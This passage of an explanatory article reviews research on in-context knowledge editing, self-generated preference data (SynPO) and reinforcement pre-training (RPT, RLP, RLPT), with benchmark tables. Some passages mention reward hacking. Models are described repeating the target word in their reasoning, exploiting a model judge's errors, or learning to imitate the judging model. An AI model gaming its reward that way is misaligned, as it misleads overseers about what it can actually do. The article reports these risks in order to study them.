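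Zheng and colleagues tested IKE on 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a data set that mostly replaces true facts with false ones so that the model cannot already have learned the new answers. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actor Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The model should then answer "English" to paraphrased questions about her mother tongue, but still answer "French" when asked about Montesquieu's. Unrelated questions like the one about Montesquieu are hard because they share the edited fact's old answer.

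The main comparison used GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. ROME finds a feed-forward layer that seems to hold the fact and rewrites part of that layer. MEND trains a second network to make an ordinary fine-tuning step more targeted. "New fact alone" puts the fact in the prompt without demonstrations.

| Method on GPT-J | Success | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Old answers forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
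| No edit | 16.2 | 15.9 | 83.2 | – |
| Fine-tuning | 99.9 | 96.4 | 11.9 | 94.1% |
| MEND | 90.4 | 53.4 | 57.6 | – |
| ROME | 100 | 99.6 | 78.5 | 99.3% |
| New fact alone | 99.7 | 91.0 | 37.9 | 64.1% |
| IKE | 100 | 95.2 | 77.0 | 50.5% |

IKE performed nearly as well as ROME without changing any of the model's parameters. According to the abstract, IKE has far fewer side effects, but ROME preserved slightly more of the unrelated facts. IKE did favor the correct answers about those facts more strongly, making them on average 35 percentage points more probable than the edited answer, compared with 5 points for ROME.

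The scoring is also lenient, because an edit counts as a success if the new answer is more probable than the old one. A model that gives the new answer, "Astana", a probability of 0.04 and the old one, "Nur-Sultan", 0.03 would pass, although it would probably write something else.

The demonstrations mainly affected the score on unrelated facts. Without the retain examples, that score fell from 77.0 to 11.5, because the model gave the new answer to almost everything. Choosing demonstrations at random cut it to 45.0. Without the update examples, the paraphrase score fell from 95.2 to 73.8. Dropping the copy examples made little difference.

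Zheng and colleagues also used Dong's 2022 score for detecting false facts to check whether an edit spread to other relations. For example, if an edit changes a person's birthplace to Kenya, the model should not become just as likely to give Kenya as the place where the person died. With a cutoff of 1.1, 24.1% of ROME's edits failed this check, compared with 1.7% of IKE's. With the original cutoff of 1, nearly all edits passed for every method.

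An old answer counted as forgotten if its probability fell by more than half. Forgetting does no harm when the old answer was wrong, but it matters for facts that change over time. Zheng and colleagues therefore entered a series of changes, such as successive US presidents, and asked about the earliest one. IKE kept 88% of the original probability and ROME kept 0.08%. IKE had an easier task because its prompt still contained all the earlier facts.

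On OPT-175B, IKE's overall score was 94.1, compared with 58.1 for a prompt containing only the new fact. The team considered ROME too computationally demanding to run at that size, so the test shows that IKE works on a large model but doesn't establish whether it outperforms parameter editing there.

### Objections to editing through the prompt

Because the edit lasts only as long as the prompt, someone has to supply the fact again every time, and the longer prompt makes every answer more expensive. But the edit is easy to inspect and undo, and users can apply it to a commercial model whose parameters they cannot access.

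Prompt space is a more serious limit. GPT-J can process only 2,048 tokens at once, and one edit with its 32 demonstrations takes up much of that. Zheng and colleagues suggest, but did not test, keeping the edits in an outside store and retrieving only the one that a question needs. In 100 cases, they replaced the short facts with longer passages from Wikipedia. IKE scored 75 on the edited facts and 73 on unrelated ones, compared with 65 and 64 for the passage alone, a much smaller advantage than it had with short facts.

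Editing one fact may also leave the model's answers about related facts unchanged. If an edit makes Joe Biden the US president, the answer about the first lady should change too. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tests whether edits carry over to related facts in this way. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing parameters, but it still left many related answers wrong. A model can reason from a fact in its prompt, whereas a parameter edit may change little beyond the one association.

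### Tests under realistic conditions

Until 2025, most reported success rates came from tests that gave the edited model a lot of help. For *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 ordinary questions and used six methods to correct a model's wrong answers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier reports.

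Two features of the older tests explain most of the gap. The first is teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier words of an answer as it predicts the next one. A model that misses "Horacio" in "Horacio Coppola" is still given "Horacio" before it predicts the second word. The older tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. When the right answer was "April 1st", one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", and the cutoff removed the mistake. In one comparison, letting models finish their answers lowered ROME's success on Llama-3-8b from 95.4% to 47.8%.

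After 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell further, to about 10%, and ROME's fell to almost zero. One fine-tuning method did better, at 40.5%. Later edits disrupted earlier ones and damaged unrelated answers. Yang and colleagues place CaliNet among the methods that add parameters, but they tested two newer methods of that type, so their results do not measure CaliNet directly.

Yang and colleagues left out prompt editing. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (He, Song and colleagues, 2025) included it and let each model write its answers without hints. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3.1-8B after a long series of edits. AlphaEdit is a newer method related to ROME, ICE is a simpler form of prompt editing, and SCR searches a store of new facts and adds what it finds to the prompt.

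| Method | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 4.7 | 52.4 |
| ICE | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.9 | 53.8 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

Parameter-editing methods can often correct a single fact, but most of them cannot keep a model up to date through a long series of changes. Edits can also harm abilities other than factual recall. In a model built for step-by-step reasoning, 100 ROME edits reduced average accuracy on five mathematics tests from 53% to zero, although AlphaEdit caused almost no loss. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports that on Llama 3, accuracy on edited facts fell by 38.2% when the text before the question contained the old answer.

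Prompt edits held up much better, but part of IKE's success comes from the test's design. The test by He and colleagues gave IKE the right fact for every question, so the number of edits could not affect it. SCR had to find the fact itself, so its results better indicate how prompt editing would perform in real use. SCR still beat every method that changes parameters, which supports the suggestion by Zheng and colleagues to combine prompt editing with a searchable store.

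IKE's demonstrations had protected unrelated facts on GPT-J, but here IKE scored well below the unedited model on such facts, and ICE scored above it. On a second data set, ICE also beat IKE on the edited facts themselves, by 75.7% to 60.1%. Newer models can follow a plain statement well, so they may gain little from 32 examples of how to use one. How much IKE disturbs unrelated facts is uncertain, because other tests give very different figures. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 64% for IKE on unrelated facts with Llama-2-7B, while He and colleagues report 1.9% for the chat version of that model on the same data set. Differences in scoring probably account for much of the gap.

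Researchers building on IKE have kept its three kinds of demonstration but changed how they choose them. *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization* (2025) describes an edit that failed under IKE, probably because the retain examples mixed questions about languages with questions about places. When a trained retriever picked only examples about places, the model answered both the original question and a paraphrase correctly. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also trains the selection, aiming to balance making the edit succeed, applying it to paraphrases and leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

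## Self-generated data and reinforcement learning at Microsoft Research

CaliNet and IKE both need a person or a database to supply the right fact. In later work with Li Dong and Furu Wei, Dong looks for training signals that nobody has to write by hand. In a 2024 paper, most of the signal comes from the model's own answers, and in a 2025 paper it comes from ordinary text.

### How a model writes its own training data

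Developers often use preference data, which consists of prompts that each have a better and a worse answer, to turn a pretrained model into a helpful assistant. People or stronger models usually pick the better answer, which is slow and expensive. In *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data*, Qingxiu Dong, Li Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed SynPO, a method in which the model produces most of this data itself. SynPO still needs a starting set, or seed, of 18,000 prompts with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model from OpenAI.

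SynPO begins by teaching a copy of the model to write prompts. The copy learns to turn three keywords into a prompt, where two of the words come from a real seed prompt and one comes from an unrelated prompt. It therefore learns to ignore a word that doesn't fit. Given "tomato", "balcony" and "invoice", it might write "How do I grow tomatoes on a small balcony?" The team then feeds it keywords from random web pages to get about 50,000 new prompts per round. Each round has four steps:

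1. Another copy of the starting model learns to be an "improver". It practices on the seed prompts, rewriting the current model's answers into GPT-4 Turbo's answers.
2. The current model answers the new prompts, and the improver rewrites those answers. The rewritten version becomes the better answer. The worse answer is what the starting model writes for the same prompt.
3. A scoring model rates both answers, and the team keeps only pairs with a clear gap. It adds 10,000 of these to a growing collection.
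4. The team trains the starting model again on the whole collection. The result is the current model for the next round.

The last step uses an existing method, SimPO, which minimizes

−log σ(β × [average log p(better answer) − average log p(worse answer)] − γ)

The averages are per token, so a long answer gets no advantage from its length alone. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the team sets β and γ. Suppose β is 10, γ is 1.6, and the model gives the better answer an average log-probability of −1.0 and the worse one −1.1. The loss is then −log σ(−0.6), or about 1.04. If training moves the averages to −0.9 and −1.2, the loss falls to about 0.22. A low loss requires the better answer's average to exceed the worse one's by a margin.

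### Gains and reinforced errors

The team ran four rounds on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, after ordinary fine-tuning on conversations. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard give the percentage of prompts on which the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the model's answer to one from a GPT-4 model. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for answer length. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with definite answers.

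| Round | Mistral: AlpacaEval | Mistral: Arena-Hard | Mistral: GSM8K | Llama: AlpacaEval | Llama: Arena-Hard | Llama: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.6 | 2.0 | 34.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 51.9 |
| 1 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 36.4 | 10.6 | 11.6 | 56.1 |
| 2 | 25.7 | 20.8 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 24.6 | 56.3 |
| 3 | 31.7 | 24.1 | 25.3 | 28.6 | 32.5 | 55.3 |
| 4 | 34.0 | 22.8 | 31.1 | 32.1 | 31.4 | 55.7 |

SynPO also did better than the alternatives the team tried. Mistral scored 26.1 on AlpacaEval and Llama scored 24.8 with a method in which the model grades its own answers. Both scored about 22 when trained on an existing preference dataset.

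The term "self-boosting" overstates how much of the improvement comes from the model itself. When the team trained Llama directly on the GPT-4 Turbo answers, without synthetic prompts, the best variant scored 24.6, a gain about 70% as large as SynPO's. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge, so a model could score higher by learning to write like it. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, did not change for either model, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 16 to 18 points.

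The loop never checks whether an answer is correct. If the improver writes a fluent solution with a wrong step and the scoring model rates it highly, the solution enters the collection as a better answer and later rounds train on the mistake. This seems to have happened with Mistral, whose GSM8K score fell 11 points between rounds 1 and 3 and only partly recovered. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to the scoring model, which had 0.4 billion parameters for Mistral and 8 billion for Llama. This is plausible, but the two runs also used different language models. Training on the existing preference collection also lowered GSM8K scores for both models, so preference training itself may have caused part of the drop.

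SynPO has some protection against such errors. Each round restarts from the same model, so damage to the parameters does not carry over directly, although bad pairs stay in the collection. The team also discards answers that are more than half repetition, to prevent model collapse, a decline that can occur when models train on their own output. Arena-Hard scores peaked in round 3 for both models, but four rounds are too few to tell whether the gains would level off or reverse.

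### Predicting the next token as a reasoning task

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Qingxiu Dong, Li Dong and colleagues train a language model to write out its reasoning before predicting the next token, whereas in ordinary pretraining the model predicts it immediately. They reward the model if its prediction matches the text. This reward is verifiable, meaning that a fixed rule can check it. Verifiable rewards usually require questions with known answers, which are scarce. Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT) can use any position in any text as a question because the text already contains the answer.

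One of the paper's examples is a passage that begins "Electric force grows with charge" and continues "size and decreases with distance squared". The model sees only the beginning and makes eight attempts. In each, it reasons about what kind of text this is and which words could follow, then gives a final prediction. The rule compares that prediction with the real continuation, character by character:

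| Prediction | Reward | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| size | 1 | Matches the next token |
| size and | 1 | Matches the next two tokens |
| si | 0 | Stops in the middle of a token |
| magnitude | 0 | Means the same but does not match |

Suppose two of the eight attempts score 1 and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so the successes are 0.75 above average and the failures 0.25 below. Training makes the reasoning and predictions in the successful attempts more likely, and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts get the same score, there is nothing to learn from the comparison.

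Easy tokens would often produce eight identical scores, and many need no reasoning. The team therefore used a small model with 1.5 billion parameters to estimate the entropy of each position over its 16 most likely next tokens. Entropy is close to zero when one token is almost certain and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. The team removed the low-entropy positions before training.

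The text came from Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions that Qingxiu Dong had helped build. The starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, has 14 billion parameters and could already reason step by step. Training ran for 1,000 steps with 256 positions each, or about 256,000 positions and at least two million attempts in total. Each attempt could be up to 8,192 tokens long.

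### What the training improved

The team tested prediction on 200 held-out Omni-MATH samples, grouping positions by entropy. The table gives the percentage of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, predicting directly | 41.60 | 29.46 | 20.43 |
| Starting model, reasoning first | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| RPT-14B, reasoning first | 45.11 | 33.56 | 23.75 |

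RPT raised accuracy by three to four points over direct prediction, about as much as switching to a 32-billion-parameter version of the starting model. The much larger rise from 3.31 to 45.11 is misleading because the starting model had not been trained on this unusual task. Rewording the instructions alone could double its initial score. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on the same mathematical text in the ordinary way and tested on direct prediction, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with Omni-MATH.

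RPT also gave later training a better starting point. The team used reinforcement learning to train each model on 256 mathematics questions with known answers, then tested it on 200 others. The starting model improved from 51.2% to 52.7%, and RPT-14B from 56.3% to 58.3%. Nearly all of RPT's lead preceded this training, and the half-point difference between the two gains is equivalent to one question. Continued ordinary pretraining on the text used for RPT reduced the starting model's score to 10.7%, which makes it a weak baseline. The score probably fell because training on plain solutions disrupted the model's long reasoning.

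On two general multiple-choice tests, RPT-14B scored higher than the starting model when both could reason, with 39.0% versus 36.1% on SuperGPQA and 71.1% versus 68.9% on MMLU-Pro. The paper also reports gains of 7 and 22 points over the 32-billion-parameter model without reasoning, but its table gives 1.8 and 14.6. The larger figures are the gains over the 14-billion-parameter model without reasoning.

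Dong and colleagues argue that RPT encourages understanding instead of memorization. Part of their evidence is that RPT-14B used phrases such as "probably" and "something like" far more often when predicting tokens than the starting model did when solving problems. Predicting someone else's next word involves more guessing than solving a problem does, so the difference may come from the task rather than from RPT.

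### Is it a new way to scale pretraining?

The paper presents RPT as a new "scaling paradigm", a way to keep improving models by spending more computing power. To support this, the team fitted prediction accuracy P to the amount of computation C with

P(C) = A / C^α + P*

where A, α and P* are constants chosen to fit the data. The curve fits closely, but it has three adjustable constants and only six measurements, from step 100 to step 1,200. That is a twelvefold range of computation for one model on one kind of text, which is too narrow to predict what would happen at the scale of real pretraining.

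In *Reinforcement Mid-Training*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that RPT belongs to a stage between pretraining and final training, because its starting model could already follow instructions and reason. They also argue that RPT doesn't solve the main obstacle, the amount of computation it needs. Their own version limits the length of the reasoning, moves from easy tokens to hard ones, and uses ordinary next-token prediction for the remaining tokens. They report up to 65% better prediction than earlier methods with 21% of the reasoning length.

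Dong and colleagues list as limitations the mathematical data, the single model size and the reasoning model. They also claim that a fixed rule reduces reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task. An exact match is harder to exploit than another model's opinion. However, the rule checks whether the output matches the text, not whether it is true, so RPT can teach outdated facts just as ordinary pretraining does. *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls this kind of signal a pseudo-reward because raw text has no objective check, but describes such methods as an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning.

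### Later alternatives: RLP and RLPT

Two other teams soon published their own ways of applying reinforcement learning to ordinary text. RLP comes from NVIDIA and RLPT from Tencent.

| | RPT | RLP | RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Next token or tokens | Next token | A whole sentence |
| Reward | 1 for an exact match, otherwise 0 | How much the reasoning raises the true token's log-probability | 1 if another model judges that the meaning matches, otherwise 0 |
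| Starting models | One reasoning model | Base models, without reasoning training | Base models after instruction fine-tuning |
| Text | Competition mathematics | Web pages, textbooks, papers and reasoning problems | Web text plus mathematics questions |

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, define the reward as

r = log p(true token | text so far, reasoning) − log p̄(true token | text so far)

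where p̄ comes from a slowly updated average of the model that does not see the reasoning. In an example from NVIDIA's *RLP* page, the missing word is "sunlight", and the model reasons that the process in the text runs on energy from the sun. If this raises the word's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reasoning lowers the probability to 0.1, the reward is −0.7. RLP therefore gives credit for partial progress, and it can use any token without filtering out easy ones first.

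Models can exploit this type of reward. Dong and colleagues had warned that models trained with an earlier method, which also rewarded helpful reasoning, tended to repeat the target word in their reasoning. Hatamizadeh and colleagues update p̄ slowly partly to discourage such tricks.

The evidence that the benefit comes from more than extra computation is stronger for RLP than for RPT. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, RLP used 170 million tokens of text and averaged 43.4 on mathematics and science tests. Ordinary training with the same amount of computation used 6 billion tokens and averaged 38.0. RLP's lead shrank after further training, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues say that the gains compound. In their main experiment with this model, the lead over ordinary training on the same tokens fell from 5.2 points to 2.6. On a model with 12 billion parameters,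 it fell from 18.5 points to 2.8.

They also compared RLP directly with RPT on the small model:

| Comparison | RPT | RLP |
|---|---|---|
| Same amount of input text | 41.69 | 43.35 |
| Same computation | 35.68 | 42.86 |

In the first comparison, RPT received rewards on many more tokens and still scored slightly lower. In the second, both methods received rewards on the same number of tokens, and RPT barely improved on the untrained model, which averaged 36.0 in mathematics and 34.5 in science. Dong and colleagues had left open whether RPT works on a base model. These results suggest that it does, but only with many rewarded tokens. However, NVIDIA's team ran both methods and did not test RPT on the kind of reasoning model for which Dong and colleagues had reported results.

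*Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents RLPT, which trains a model to predict sentences instead of tokens. Training alternates between predicting the next sentence and filling in a missing sentence from the text on both sides. A second model judges whether the prediction has the same meaning as the real text. After the passage on electric force, for example, "This relation is known as Coulomb's law" could earn a reward even if the original says "This is Coulomb's Law", whereas RPT would reject it at the second word.

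At first, the judge required the prediction to match exactly one sentence in meaning, but the model often wrote the equivalent of several sentences at once. The team then accepted any prediction that matched the beginning of the real continuation, and results improved. Using a model as judge allows for paraphrase but brings back the risk that the model being trained will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

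In the paper's first version, RLPT raised the scores of an instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.7% to 64.8% on MMLU-Pro and from 20.6% to 27.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Training the models with and without RLPT further on mathematics problems with known answers reduced the AIME lead from 6.6 points to 2.3. Li and colleagues name RPT as one of the two closest earlier methods but do not test against it. They also added selected question-and-answer data for mathematics, so not all of the improvement in mathematics comes from ordinary text.

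### P versus NP and the papers of 2026

Qingxiu Dong's earliest paper with the Microsoft group used GPT-4 without training it further. In *Large Language Model for Science*, Qingxiu Dong, Li Dong and colleagues (2023) spent 97 turns of dialogue with the model on whether P equals NP (whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly). Their method, which they call Socratic reasoning, prompts the model to restate a problem, break it into parts, draw a conclusion, check it or combine several conclusions. The first 14 turns produced an outline and the other 83 filled it in, ending with the conclusion that P does not equal NP. GPT-4 did not reach this conclusion independently, since the team had told it by the third turn which answer they wanted to prove. They later steered it toward a family of problems that Ke Xu, one of the joint first authors, had studied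 since 2000. The result also agrees with a 2023 paper by Xu and Guangyan Zhou, another co-author. Researchers still generally regard P versus NP as an open problem.

In the January 2026 paper on reasoning, Tang and colleagues had a model sample several candidate tokens at each step and merge them into one to keep several options open. After reinforcement learning, the method outperformed ordinary step-by-step reasoning on difficult mathematics tests and used shorter sequences. In the March paper on learning from deployment, Dong and colleagues had a model review records of its own interactions, extract lessons that could apply elsewhere, and add them to a list. The model needs only its actions and the responses it received, not correct answers.
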